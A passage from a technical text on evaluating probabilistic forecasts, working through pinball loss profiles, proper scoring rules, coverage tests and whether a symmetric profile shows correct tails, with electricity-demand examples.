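If scores disagree about imperfect forecasts, one could let money decide. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, did this with nine models of German day-ahead electricity prices, on data from 2015 to 2023. Each day they picked the model that had done best over the previous 30 days and used its forecast to trade with a battery. They repeated the exercise with six ways of defining "best":

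- average pinball loss over all 24 hours and 99 percentiles
- pinball loss of the two quantiles used for trading, of the buying quantile alone, or of the selling quantile alone
- coverage over all 24 hours
- the share of days on which the prices in both trading hours fell on the right side of the quantiles used for trading.

The trading strategy comes from Uniejewski's *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023). The trader plans to charge the battery in the hour with the lowest median price forecast and discharge it in the hour with the highest. With an 80% interval, the trader offers to buy at any price up to the 90th percentile for the cheap hour, and to sell at any price down to the 10th percentile for the expensive one. If only one order goes through, the battery may end the day full or empty, in which case the trader places an extra order at the market price.

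Serafin and Uniejewski varied the interval from 50% to 98% and measured the average profit per megawatt-hour. Choosing models by coverage in the trading hours earned the most at almost every level. Among the pinball measures, the average over all hours and percentiles did best, especially with intervals between 50% and 70%. It did better than the pinball loss of only the quantiles used for trading, perhaps because 30 days give only 30 losses for each of those quantiles, while the full average uses over 70,000.

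The best-performing measure counts the days when the price was below the buying limit in the cheap hour and above the selling limit in the expensive one, which are exactly the days when both orders go through. Its success does not show that coverage is a better measure of forecast quality, because it describes how the strategy would have performed and a model can raise it by issuing wider intervals.

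Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, show that profits from this type of strategy are not a proper score. They analyse a simplified version in which both orders go through or neither does. A forecaster who overstates the spread gets more trades accepted but earns less on each, and can still make more profit overall.

Suppose the battery loses no energy and prices in the two hours are independent and normal, with means of 50 and 100 euros per megawatt-hour and a standard deviation of 10. With an 80% interval, the correct forecast gets both orders accepted on 81% of days and earns an average of 43.7 euros a day. A forecast with twice the true standard deviation gets them accepted on 99% of days and earns an average of 49.8 euros. The wider forecast earns more because nearly every possible trade is profitable here and it excludes fewer of them.

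Profit per completed trade gives the opposite order in this example, 53.9 euros for the correct forecast and 50.3 for the wide one. Serafin and Uniejewski measured profit per megawatt-hour, but their strategy also forces extra trades after a rejected order, and these penalise narrow intervals. The simplified model can't show how much of their result came from a bias towards wide forecasts. Without a proper score, though, higher profits are weak evidence that a forecast is closer to the truth.

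Hirsch and Ziel also show that a better trading strategy doesn't remove the problem. If a trader maximises expected profit with a battery that charges for one hour and discharges for one hour, only the choice of those two hours matters. A forecast that is badly wrong about the other 22 hours can earn the trader exactly as much as a perfect one. The same forecast could do poorly with a battery that trades over two or four hours, so a small change in equipment may change the ranking.

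### Choosing a score for a purpose

When a decision depends on one percentile, the pinball loss at that percentile is the natural measure. The utility whose shortages cost nine times as much as idle capacity needs the 90th percentile. Suppose its demand forecast errors have a standard deviation of 50 MW, but a narrow forecast puts it at 25 MW and a wide one at 100 MW. The expected pinball loss is 11.1 MW for the narrow forecast and 12.9 MW for the wide one, so the narrow forecast costs the utility less, even though demand exceeds that forecast's 90th percentile on 26% of evenings.

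If shortages cost 39 times as much, the relevant percentile is the 97.5th. The loss is then 5.6 MW for the narrow forecast and 4.9 MW for the wide one, so the utility should prefer the wide forecast. In both cases, the utility would choose the narrow forecast if it went by average pinball loss and the wide one if it went by coverage of the 95% interval.

These comparisons assume that the harm from a shortage rises in proportion to its size. If one very bad forecast could do disproportionate damage, the pinball loss and the Winkler score may penalise it too lightly. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate then, because it heavily penalises a forecast that gave the outcome very little probability. The penalty is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome zero probability. The organisers of the US influenza forecasting challenge avoided infinite penalties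 by capping the penalty at 10, which made the score improper.

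## The pinball profile of a perfect forecast

Even a forecaster who always reports the true distribution has a pinball loss at every percentile. The shape of this loss profile depends only on how the outcome is distributed, and it is the benchmark for any real forecast's profile.

### Two forms of the formula

Let $Q(\tau)$ be the true quantile of the outcome at level $\tau$, $\mu$ the mean outcome, and $h(\tau)$ the expected pinball loss of a forecaster who reports $Q(\tau)$. Write $A_\tau$ for the mean of the outcomes above that quantile and $B_\tau$ for the mean of those below it. A share $1-\tau$ of outcomes falls above the quantile, by $A_\tau-Q(\tau)$ on average, and the pinball loss gives these misses the weight $\tau$. A share $\tau$ falls below it, by $Q(\tau)-B_\tau$ on average, with the weight $1-\tau$. Adding the two parts gives

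$$h(\tau)=\tau(1-\tau)\bigl(A_\tau-Q(\tau)\bigr)+\tau(1-\tau)\bigl(Q(\tau)-B_\tau\bigr)=\tau(1-\tau)\,(A_\tau-B_\tau).$$

The quantile cancels out of the expected loss. On the cold evening, demand averages 1,163.1 MW when it is above the 95th percentile and 1,054.6 MW when it is below, a difference of 108.5 MW. The expected loss is therefore 0.95 × 0.05 × 108.5 = 5.2 MW, the same figure as before.

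The overall mean is $\mu=\tau B_\tau+(1-\tau)A_\tau$, so $h(\tau)$ also equals $\tau(\mu-B_\tau)$ and $(1-\tau)(A_\tau-\mu)$. Since $\tau B_\tau$ is the integral of the quantile function from 0 to $\tau$, the first of these becomes

$$h(\tau)=\int_0^\tau\bigl(\mu-Q(t)\bigr)\,dt,\qquad h'(\tau)=\mu-Q(\tau).$$

Bassett, Koenker and Kordas (2004), in *Pessimistic Portfolio Allocation and Choquet Expected Utility*, prove the integral form for investment returns. If a portfolio returns 5% on average but −15% on average in its worst tenth of years, the pinball loss at the 10th percentile is 0.1 × 20 = 2 percentage points. The pinball loss therefore depends on how bad the worst years are, as well as on the 10th percentile itself. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean–Risk Models*, show that the integral form holds for any outcome with a finite mean, including counts,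 whose quantiles are not always unique.

A perfect forecast's profile rises while the quantile is below the mean and falls once it is above. The slope never increases, because $Q(\tau)$ never decreases, so the profile is strictly an arch, without the flared sides of a bell, although Berrisch and Ziel say that plots of pinball loss against the percentile are usually bell-shaped.

The peak is at the percentile where the mean falls. Ogryczak (1999), in *Stochastic Dominance Relation and Linear Programming Mean–Risk Models*, shows that its height is half the mean absolute deviation from the mean. On the cold evening, that is 19.9 MW. A forecaster who reported the mean, 1,060 MW, for every percentile would have an expected loss of 19.9 MW at each one. The perfect forecast's arch touches this flat line at its peak and is below it everywhere else.

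The area under the arch is the perfect forecaster's average pinball loss. It equals a quarter of the average distance between two independent draws from the distribution. On the cold evening that distance is 56.4 MW, which gives the 14.1 MW reported earlier. Gneiting and Raftery call the expected score of a perfect forecast an entropy, or uncertainty measure.

### Why the losses are small at the ends

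At $\tau=0$ the integral is over an interval of zero length, and at $\tau=1$ it equals the mean minus itself. So if the outcome has a finite mean, the profile of every perfect forecast starts and ends at zero.

For a standard normal outcome, the gap between the mean above the quantile and the mean below it grows from 1.60 at the median to 2.69 at the 99th percentile. But the factor $\tau(1-\tau)$ falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, so the loss, which is their product, falls from 0.399 to 0.027. The loss at the 99th percentile is low because of this factor, so it doesn't show that the tail forecast is good.

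An imperfect forecast can also have low losses at extreme percentiles. The narrow forecast in the earlier comparison, with half the true standard deviation, had a loss of 0.072 at the 99th percentile. That is less than a fifth of its loss at the median, and the error shows only in comparison with the perfect forecast, because 0.072 is 2.7 times the perfect forecast's loss at the same percentile.

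How quickly the arch falls depends on the tail. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) gives formulas for $A_\tau$, the mean above a quantile, from which the profile follows as $h(\tau)=(1-\tau)(A_\tau-\mu)$. The paper covers the Pareto distribution, which is often used for outcomes with rare, enormous values. With a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 1.5, this distribution has a mean of 3 and an infinite variance. The perfect forecaster's loss peaks at 1.15 near the 81st percentile and is still 0.62 at the 99th, compared with 0.02 at the 1st. It is 0.30 at the 99.9th percentile and eventually falls to zero.

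In an extreme case, the usual grid of percentiles can miss the fall entirely. Ogryczak compares two investments with a mean return of zero. The first returns −20 or 20 with equal probability. The second returns −1,000 or 1,000 with a probability of 1% each, and 0 otherwise. Both profiles peak at 10. The first profile is a triangle that peaks at the median and falls to 0.2 at the 1st and 99th percentiles. The second reaches 10 by the 1st percentile and stays there until the 99th, so even a perfect forecaster's losses at those 99 percentiles would form a flat line.

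### Symmetric profiles and symmetric outcomes

A perfect forecaster's profile is symmetric around the median if and only if the outcome's distribution is symmetric. Ogryczak states that a symmetric distribution gives a symmetric profile, and both this and the converse follow from the profile's slope.

Suppose first that $h(\tau)=h(1-\tau)$ at every level. Differentiating both sides gives $\mu-Q(\tau)=-\bigl(\mu-Q(1-\tau)\bigr)$, or

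$$Q(\tau)+Q(1-\tau)=2\mu.$$

The 5th percentile must then be as far below the mean as the 95th is above it, and the same must be true of every other such pair, so the distribution is symmetric by definition.

Now suppose the distribution is symmetric, so that this equation holds. The derivative of $h(\tau)-h(1-\tau)$ is $2\mu-Q(\tau)-Q(1-\tau)$, which is zero. The difference is therefore constant, and since it is zero at $\tau=0.5$, it is zero everywhere. If outcomes never fall within some range, the quantile function jumps and the profile has a corner there, but isolated corners don't affect the argument.

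The proof needs equal losses at every pair of percentiles. Equal losses at the 5th and 95th alone show only that the lowest 5% of outcomes are on average as far below the mean as the highest 5% are above it. Similarly, equal losses at the 1st and 99th percentiles, the ends of the usual grid, show only that the outermost 1% on each side are equally far from the mean on average. One side could still contain much more extreme values than the other.

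Adding a constant to the outcome leaves the profile unchanged, and changing the units only rescales it, so neither affects its symmetry. The profile determines the distribution except for its mean, because $Q(\tau)=\mu-h'(\tau)$.

### Normal, exponential and lognormal outcomes

For a standard normal outcome, the profile is $h(\tau)=\varphi(z_\tau)$, the normal density at the true quantile. For an exponential outcome with mean 1, it is

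$$h(\tau)=-(1-\tau)\ln(1-\tau).$$

A lognormal outcome is one whose logarithm is normal. With a median of $m$ and a log standard deviation of $\sigma$, its profile is

$$h(\tau)=m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}\bigl(\tau-\Phi(z_\tau-\sigma)\bigr).$$

The table uses a lognormal outcome with $m=10$ and $\sigma=0.1$. Its standard deviation is about 1, which makes it easy to compare with the normal.

| Percentile | Normal | Exponential | Lognormal |
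|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| 5th | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.095 |
| 25th | 0.318 | 0.216 | 0.308 |
| 50th | 0.399 | 0.347 | 0.400 |
| 75th | 0.318 | 0.347 | 0.330 |
| 95th | 0.103 | 0.150 | 0.112 |
| 99th | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

The formulas of Norton and colleagues give the same values. For example, the mean of an exponential outcome above its 95th percentile is $\ln 20+1=3.996$. Subtracting the overall mean of 1 and multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.150.

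The exponential profile is lopsided even though the forecast is correct in both tails. Its peak is 0.368, near the 63rd percentile, and the loss at the 95th percentile is about three times the loss at the 5th. The losses differ because the highest 5% of outcomes average 3.00 above the mean, while the lowest 5% average only 0.97 below it.

The lognormal profile is harder to judge by eye. Its peak is at the 52nd percentile, almost in the centre. The loss at the 95th percentile is 18% higher than at the 5th, but the difference is only 4% of the height of the arch. The ratio of these two losses is close to $e^{1.645\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the log standard deviation, so it grows with the spread. The loss at the 95th percentile is about 9% higher when $\sigma = 0.05$ and 39% higher when $\sigma = 0.2$.

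If the same forecaster computes the losses on the logarithm of the outcome, the profile is exactly symmetric, with a loss of 0.0103 at both the 5th and 95th percentiles. Only the scale of measurement has changed, so anyone interpreting the symmetry of a profile needs to know whether the losses are in megawatts or in logarithms.

### Pooling many days

Published profiles average the losses over many days, and a perfect forecaster issues a different distribution each day. If day $t$ has mean $\mu_t$ and quantile function $Q_t$, the expected profile over $T$ days is

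$$\bar h(\tau)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t(\tau)=\int_0^\tau\bigl(\bar\mu-\bar Q(s)\bigr)\,ds,$$

where $\bar\mu$ and $\bar Q$ are the averages of the daily means and quantile functions. The earlier proof applies without change, so the pooled profile is symmetric exactly when the average quantile function is.

The average quantile function usually differs from the quantile function of the pooled outcomes. Bassett and colleagues explain that quantile functions add up when variables always rise and fall together. $\bar Q$ therefore describes what the average outcome would be if every day landed at the same percentile of its own distribution. The formula holds even if real days don't behave this way.

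In the utility example, only the mean changes from evening to evening, so the ideal forecaster's pooled profile is the same as on the cold evening alone. That forecaster's loss at the 90th percentile is 8.8 MW, compared with 12.4 MW for the climatological forecaster, who issues the wider distribution of demand over all evenings. The ideal forecaster's pooled profile would be symmetric even if the histogram of demand were skewed, as long as each evening's own distribution was symmetric.

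#### Days that cancel

Skewed days can produce a symmetric pooled profile. Suppose that on half of all evenings demand is skewed upwards, with the shape of an exponential distribution and a standard deviation of 50 MW. On the other half it has the mirror image of that distribution. A perfect forecaster has these expected losses:

| Evenings | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed upwards | 2.4 MW | 7.5 MW |
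| Skewed downwards | 7.5 MW | 2.4 MW |
| All | 5.0 MW | 5.0 MW |

The pooled profile is symmetric at every percentile. It is identical to the profile of a perfect forecast of demand that follows the same logistic distribution, with a scale of 25 MW, every evening. A logistic distribution is symmetric and looks like a normal distribution with slightly heavier tails.

They matter to the utility, though. The 95th percentile of demand is 100 MW above the mean on evenings when demand is skewed upwards, but only 47 MW above it on the others. Separate profiles for the two kinds of evening would show the difference, if the utility can tell in advance which kind to expect.

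#### Days with a wide spread

Days with more uncertainty weigh more in the pooled profile, as peak hours outweighed night hours in the earlier example. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) finds that when the CRPS is averaged over two normal variables with different spreads, the one with the larger spread also weighs more, while the logarithmic score gives both equal weight.

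If demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 MW in peak hours and 10 MW in night hours, the perfect forecaster's pooled profile exactly matches that of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 MW.

A few very uncertain days can therefore make the whole profile lopsided. Suppose demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 MW on nine evenings in ten, and exponentially distributed with a standard deviation of 100 MW on the tenth, which is stormy. The pooled loss is 1.4 MW at the 5th percentile and 2.4 MW at the 95th, which is 71% higher, although demand is symmetric on 90% of evenings. If the evaluator divided each evening's losses by its true standard deviation before averaging, the difference would be only 10%.

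Cancellation depends on spread in the same way. If demand has the exponential shape every evening, one evening skewed downwards with a standard deviation of 100 MW can offset ten evenings skewed upwards with a standard deviation of 10 MW each. The pooled profile would then be symmetric, even though demand was skewed upwards on ten of the eleven evenings.

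## Whether a symmetric pinball profile shows that both tails are right

In the 2023 version of their study of power consumption in North-East England, Baviera and Messuti use the shape of the pinball profile as evidence about the tails. They write that an asymmetric profile indicates that the forecast does not reproduce both tails equally accurately, while a symmetric one suggests that it adequately describes the shape of the true distribution. Their best model had the most symmetric profile, and they conclude that it reproduces both tails equally well. They care about the lower tail as well as the upper because very low consumption can lead to negative electricity prices.

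Reading a symmetric pinball profile this way means claiming both that the two tails are equally accurate and that they are right. The second claim is stronger, because two equally accurate tails can both be badly wrong.

Other energy forecasters have reported symmetric profiles without drawing either conclusion. *Forecasting Framework for Open Access Time Series in Energy* (2016), which forecast Hungarian electricity load for one September, describes its profile as almost symmetrical, with higher losses near the median.

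### Household consumption in North-East England

Baviera and Messuti had three years of daily consumption data for the households served by one large supplier. Consumption averaged 633 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day and was more than three times as high in winter as in summer. They fitted their models to the two years up to March 2016, then forecast every percentile from the 1st to the 99th for each day of the following year. The models used the weather that actually occurred in the test year, so the results do not include the uncertainty of weather forecasts.

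Their own model, GPX, predicts the logarithm of consumption. It starts with a trend, a seasonal pattern and the previous day's value, then predicts what remains with a Gaussian process, which lets days with similar weather have similar errors. Each day's forecast is a normal distribution for log consumption. In the 2020 version, Baviera and Messuti compared GPX with two other models, and GPX had the lowest pinball loss and Winkler score. The 2023 version added a third benchmark, and GPX had the lowest pinball loss at every percentile.

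The 2020 version also tabulates the coverage of GPX's intervals. The miss counts below follow from those coverages and the 365 days of the test year.

| Interval | Coverage | Expected misses | Actual misses | Kupiec statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 36.5 | 53 | 7.4 |
| 95% | 91.0% | 18.3 | 33 | 10.2 |
| 99% | 98.4% | 3.7 | 6 | 1.3 |

The text of the 2020 version gives a coverage of 95.89%, which matches none of these figures. The table is probably right about the 99% interval at least, because six misses in 365 days give the test statistic of 1.28 that Baviera and Messuti report for it. The 2023 version reports the same statistic but replaces the table with a plot, and describes GPX's coverage as very close to the stated levels.

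### The Kupiec and Christoffersen tests

The last column of the table comes from a test that Kupiec proposed in 1995 for checking banks' risk models. It asks whether the number of misses is further from the expected number than chance would explain. With $m$ misses in $n$ days and a stated miss probability of $\alpha$, the statistic is

$$K=2\left[m\ln\frac{m/n}{\alpha}+(n-m)\ln\frac{1-m/n}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

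It is zero when the share of misses is exactly $\alpha$. If the interval is correct and misses are independent, it exceeds 2.7 about 10% of the time and 6.6 about 1% of the time.

Baviera and Messuti report the test only for the 99% interval, which passes. The same formula gives 7.4 for the 90% interval and 10.2 for the 95% interval, so both fail even at the 1% significance level. With a single year of data, the test is easiest to pass for the 99% interval, because a correct 99% interval produces so few misses. An interval that missed 2% of outcomes instead of 1% would still pass at the 10% significance level more than half the time.

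Christoffersen's test, from 1998, also looks at the order of the misses. An interval can have the right number of misses but concentrate them in one bad month. The test compares two descriptions of the record. In one, every day has the same miss probability $\alpha$. In the other, the probability is $p_0$ after a day when the outcome fell inside the interval and $p_1$ after a miss, with both estimated from the data. Write $n_{01}$ for the number of times a miss followed a hit, $n_{11}$ for the number of times a miss followed a miss, and $n_{00}$ and $n_{10}$ for the number of times a hit followed a hit or a miss. The statistic is

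$$C=2\ln\frac{(1-p_0)^{n_{00}}\,p_0^{\,n_{01}}\,(1-p_1)^{n_{10}}\,p_1^{\,n_{11}}}{(1-\alpha)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\,\alpha^{\,n_{01}+n_{11}}}.$$

A high value can mean that misses cluster, that there are too many or too few of them, or both. The threshold at the 10% significance level is 4.6. GPX's 99% interval scored 1.49, the value for six misses with no two on consecutive days. All three benchmarks failed both tests by a wide margin.

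Neither test distinguishes a miss above the interval from a miss below it. To check both tails, an evaluator has to run the Kupiec test separately at each end, with $\alpha/2$ in place of $\alpha$.

### Two symmetric profiles from New England

In *Neural Network Middle-Term Probabilistic Forecasting of Daily Power Consumption*, Baviera and Azzone then compared GPX with a small neural network and two other models on daily consumption in New England. They describe the profiles of both GPX and the neural network as symmetric, but GPX's average pinball loss was 3.04 gigawatt-hours, 41% higher than the neural network's 2.15. Such a large difference between two forecasts of the same series gives some reason to doubt that symmetry shows a forecast has the right distribution. Both forecasts could still be calibrated if the neural network used more information, but then symmetry would not help choose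 between them.

All four models passed the test for the number of misses, but none passed Christoffersen's, so their misses came in clusters. A pinball profile can't show this, because it is an average over days and doesn't depend on their order.

### What the reading assumes

To get from a symmetric profile to two correct tails, one has to assume that:

- a perfect forecast of this outcome would have a symmetric profile
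- an error in one tail would tilt the profile enough to notice
- no wrong forecast has a symmetric profile.

The third assumption fails even in the simplest case, a normal outcome. The other two hold in some circumstances.

### When a perfect forecast is symmetric

As shown earlier, a perfect forecast has a symmetric profile only if the outcome's distribution is symmetric or the skews of different days cancel in the average. For power consumption, symmetry depends on the scale. GPX's forecasts are symmetric for the logarithm of consumption, so they are skewed upwards in megawatt-hours.

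It isn't clear which scale Baviera and Messuti used for the losses. In their list of symbols, they define the outcome in the pinball formula as log consumption, but they call the same symbol actual consumption when they describe the coverage check. The scale doesn't affect coverage, because taking logarithms of the outcome and the ends of the interval doesn't change whether the outcome falls inside, but it does affect pinball loss.

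The difference is probably small here. GPX's point forecasts were wrong by 4.59% on average. If the errors were normal, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06 in log consumption. If the losses were in megawatt-hours, a perfect forecast with that much uncertainty would have a loss about 10% higher at the 95th percentile than at the 5th. On a plot of the whole profile, the gap would be less than 3% of the curve's height, so few readers would notice it.

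When the outcome is strongly skewed, treating a symmetric pinball profile as a sign that both tails are right can favour the wrong forecast. Suppose the outcome is exponential with a mean of 1. A perfect forecast has pinball losses of 0.049 at the 5th percentile and 0.150 at the 95th. A normal forecast with the correct mean and standard deviation, both 1, has losses of 0.082 and 0.153. Its profile is more symmetric than the perfect forecast's, but both its tails are wrong. It gives a 16% chance to negative values, which never occur, and its 95th percentile is too low, so outcomes exceed it 7.1% of the time instead of 5%.

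A forecaster could even make the profile exactly symmetric by spoiling the lower half. If a forecast quantile $q$ is negative, every outcome is above it, and the expected loss is $\tau(1-q)$. The perfect forecast's loss at the mirror-image percentile, $1-\tau$, is $-\tau\ln\tau$. The two are equal when

$$q=1+\ln\tau.$$

This gives −2.0 at the 5th percentile, where the correct value is 0.05, and −0.39 at the 25th, where the correct value is 0.29. The formula applies up to the 37th percentile, where $q$ reaches zero. Between there and the median, the forecaster can match the losses with positive values that are too low. The resulting forecast has a perfectly symmetric profile but assigns a 37% probability to negative values, which can't occur.

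### When an error in one tail tilts the profile

For a symmetric outcome, a large error in one tail does make the profile visibly asymmetric. If the outcome is standard normal and a forecaster gets the lower half right but halves the distance between the median and every percentile above it, the pinball loss is 0.157 at the 95th percentile and 0.103 at the 5th. The right side of the plot would look too high.

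Smaller errors are harder to see. The forecaster in the earlier example places the upper percentiles 20% too close to the median, so outcomes exceed the forecast 95th percentile nearly twice as often as they should. For a standard normal outcome, the loss at that percentile is 0.110 instead of 0.103, a difference of under 2% of the profile's height.

A constant bias is even worse, because it makes both tails wrong. The table shows forecasts that have the correct shape but are too low by different fractions of a standard deviation.

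| Too low by | Miss rate below 5th percentile | Miss rate above 95th percentile | Loss at 5th | Loss at 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| 0.25 | 2.9% | 8.2% | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 12.6% | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 26.0% | 0.134 | 0.189 |

With a bias of half a standard deviation, outcomes are eight times as likely to fall above the interval as below it, but the two losses differ by only 6%. The largest gap between mirror-image percentiles in the profile is about 0.010, or 2% of the curve's height, and occurs near the 16th and 84th percentiles.

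The gap is small because the errors at the two ends have nearly the same cost. By the approximation given earlier, a bias of $\delta$ raises each loss by about $\tfrac12 f\,\delta^2$, where $f$ is the density at the true quantile. The density is the same at both ends of a symmetric distribution, so this part cancels when one compares them. What remains comes from the next term of the expansion. For a forecast that is too low by $\delta$, the loss at an upper percentile exceeds the loss at its mirror image by approximately

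$$\tfrac13\,|f'|\,\delta^3,$$

where $f'$ is the slope of the density at the true quantile. Halving the bias therefore cuts the tilt to about an eighth, while the miss rates move back towards 5% much more slowly. At a bias of one standard deviation the tilt is obvious, but by then a quarter of all outcomes are above the 95th percentile.

Counting misses at each end is much more sensitive to this error. Over 365 days, a forecast that was half a standard deviation too low would have about 46 outcomes above its 95th percentile and 6 below its 5th, instead of about 18 of each. These counts give Kupiec statistics of 32 and 12, so both ends would fail the test by a wide margin.

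### Wrong forecasts with symmetric profiles

The narrow and wide forecasts compared earlier have half and twice the true standard deviation. The narrow one's 90% interval covers only 59% of outcomes. Yet each forecast has the same loss at the 5th and 95th percentiles, 0.157 for the narrow one and 0.165 for the wide one.

The profile is exactly symmetric in both cases. If the outcome and the forecast are both symmetric around the same centre, reflecting them around it only swaps the lower and upper tails, so the losses must match at every pair of percentiles. This is true whatever the spread or the shape of the tails.

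Errors of shape can therefore also leave the profile symmetric. The Laplace distribution is symmetric like the normal but has heavier tails. If outcomes follow it and the forecaster issues a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation, the profile is still symmetric, but 1.9% of outcomes exceed the forecast 99th percentile and 0.63% exceed the 99.9th, over six times the expected 0.1%.

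GPX's coverage suggests a milder error of the same kind. If its forecasts of log consumption had the right centre and the errors were normal, the three coverages in the table would correspond to a standard deviation understated by between 7% and 14%. With an understatement of 12%, the loss at each end of a 90% interval would be 0.105 in units of the true standard deviation, compared with 0.103 for a correct forecast. The profile would remain exactly symmetric, so its shape would give no sign that the intervals missed too often.

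A profile can also be exactly symmetric when the two tails are wrong in opposite directions, because a percentile forecast that is too close to the median can have the same loss as one that is too far from it. For example, the 5th and 95th percentiles of a standard normal outcome are −1.64 and 1.64. If a forecaster puts them at −2.05 and 1.32, the loss is 0.110 at each, but 9.4% of outcomes fall above the upper forecast and only 2.0% fall below the lower one. The forecaster could make errors like these at every pair of percentiles, and the whole profile would be symmetric.

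If the outcome is known to be symmetric, an exactly symmetric profile means that the excess loss, the part due to errors in the forecast, is the same in both tails. But the miss rates can still differ, and both errors can be large.

Baviera's later work puts more weight on coverage. In *Tailoring the Tails*, Baviera and Manzoni (2024) call reliability the crucial measure of a model's quality in applications, especially for predicting tails. In a talk on the paper, they showed intervals for New England consumption that were overconfident on new data, and proposed changing the training loss. Their loss adds the pinball losses at the two ends of an interval, but multiplies the part that comes from the interval's width by $1-\lambda$, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

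Reducing the penalty on width makes the model produce wider intervals. With $\lambda=0.5$, the best "90% interval" under the new loss contains 95% of outcomes, because widening the interval lowers the expected loss until only 2.5% of outcomes fall beyond each end. The new loss is therefore not proper, and it would be a poor way to compare finished forecasts. It may still be useful in training if it offsets a model's tendency to produce intervals that are too narrow on new data, which an evaluator can check by measuring coverage.

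### What an asymmetric profile can show

A lopsided profile supports a firmer conclusion when the evaluator has good reason to think the outcome is symmetric. A perfect forecast would then have a symmetric profile, so a clear asymmetry in a long record is evidence of an error. The side with the higher losses has the larger excess over the perfect forecast's losses, which suggests where to look for the error. In the example with a large bias, the loss is higher at the top because the forecast is too low.

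The evaluator needs evidence for the symmetry that doesn't come from the forecast. GPX assumes normal errors in log consumption, but that assumption is not evidence that the errors are symmetric. A histogram of the errors, or of the errors divided by each day's forecast standard deviation, would be a better start.

Comparing models on the same days also helps. GPX had a lower loss than the benchmarks at all 99 percentiles, which is good evidence that it was more accurate that year, whether or not its loss profile was symmetric. This result is stronger than the one about shape, but it shows only that GPX's tails were better than those of three models whose 99% intervals failed badly.

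Comparing the models' symmetry is less informative. A model that leaves out some weather information could have a lopsided profile because cold spells push consumption up more than mild ones push it down. Given that model's inputs, consumption is skewed, and the forecast might be correct in both tails. A model with more information could remove the skewness and have a symmetric profile but still forecast too small a spread.

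### Comparing the realised profile with the implied one

A better benchmark than a mirror image is the profile that the forecast itself implies. If outcomes really followed the forecast distribution, its expected loss at each percentile would be the perfect forecast's loss for that distribution. For a normal forecast with standard deviation $s$, this implied loss is

$$h_F(\tau)=s\,\varphi(z_\tau).$$

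The forecaster who reports half the true standard deviation has an implied loss of 0.052 at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The realised loss is 0.157, three times as high. This comparison doesn't require knowing the true distribution, because both losses can be calculated from the forecasts and outcomes.

Statisticians already use this idea with scores that evaluate whole distributions. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) defines the entropy of a forecast as its average score on outcomes drawn from the forecast itself. In *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022) use an entropy test, which checks whether the realised score differs from this entropy on average. They credit Tsyplakov (2014) with pointing out that the two should agree for an autocalibrated forecast of a single quantity.

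For each occasion $t$, the test takes the difference

$$D_t=S(F_t,y_t)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim F_t}\,S(F_t,X),$$

where $S$ is a proper score written as a penalty. A positive average means that the forecasts did worse than they implied, so the forecaster was overconfident. A negative average means the forecaster was underconfident. The test itself is a t-test of whether the average is zero, with standard errors that allow for correlation between nearby occasions.

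Knüppel and colleagues illustrate it with 1,000 draws of two correlated normal outcomes. The forecaster reports half the true variance, and under the logarithmic score the differences are clearly positive on average. Knüppel and colleagues also suggest plotting $D_t$ over time, which can reveal periods when a forecaster was overconfident. For a model like GPX, such a plot could show whether the model understated uncertainty mostly in winter.

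The same argument applies to the pinball loss at a single percentile, so one can compare the realised profile with the implied one at every percentile. The table does this for the examples above.

| Outcome and forecast | Realised loss, 5th and 95th | Implied loss, 5th and 95th |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correct | 0.103, 0.103 | 0.103, 0.103 |
| Normal, half the true spread | 0.157, 0.157 | 0.052, 0.052 |
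| Normal, twice the true spread | 0.165, 0.165 | 0.206, 0.206 |
| Normal, too low by 0.5 | 0.113, 0.120 | 0.103, 0.103 |
| Exponential, correct | 0.049, 0.150 | 0.049, 0.150 |
| Exponential, normal forecast | 0.082, 0.153 | 0.103, 0.103 |

The realised loss matches the implied loss for both correct forecasts, including the one with the lopsided profile, and for none of the wrong ones. For the normal forecast of an exponential outcome, the comparison also shows which way each tail is wrong. The realised loss is below the implied loss at the 5th percentile, where the true tail is shorter than the forecast's, and above it at the 95th, where the true tail is longer.

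Comparing the realised loss with the implied loss is also a more sensitive test for errors in spread than looking at the realised loss alone. If a forecast understates the standard deviation by 12%, about as much as GPX's coverage suggests, the realised loss at the 95th percentile rises by only 2%. But the implied loss falls by 12%, so the realised loss is 16% above it. At the median, the gap over 365 independent days would be about three standard errors. Daily errors in power consumption are not independent, so one real year would provide weaker evidence.

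Comparing realised with implied losses is less sensitive to bias. When the forecast is too low by half a standard deviation, realised losses exceed the implied ones by 0.010 at the 5th percentile and 0.017 at the 95th, so the evaluator can tell that something is wrong but not clearly what. The evaluator can separate the tails by comparing only the average distance by which outcomes fall beyond each percentile, counting zero when they don't. For a correct forecast, this average is 0.021 at each end. Here it is 0.006 below the 5th percentile and 0.063 above the 95th, so the forecast is evidently too low.

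#### Calculating the implied profile

For normal forecasts the formula above is enough. GPX's forecasts have a different standard deviation each day, so its implied profile for log consumption is $\varphi(z_\tau)$ times the average standard deviation. For other distributions, the forecaster can draw a large sample from each day's forecast, compute the pinball loss of the forecast quantile on each draw, and average the losses. Knüppel and colleagues use 5,000 draws in their example.

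An evaluator who has only the 99 percentiles could treat each one as a possible outcome, but this leaves out the most extreme values. For a standard normal forecast, this shortcut gives an implied loss of 0.097 at the 95th percentile instead of 0.103, which would make a correct forecaster look slightly overconfident. The evaluator would need to assume something about the distribution beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles.

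#### Errors that the comparison can miss

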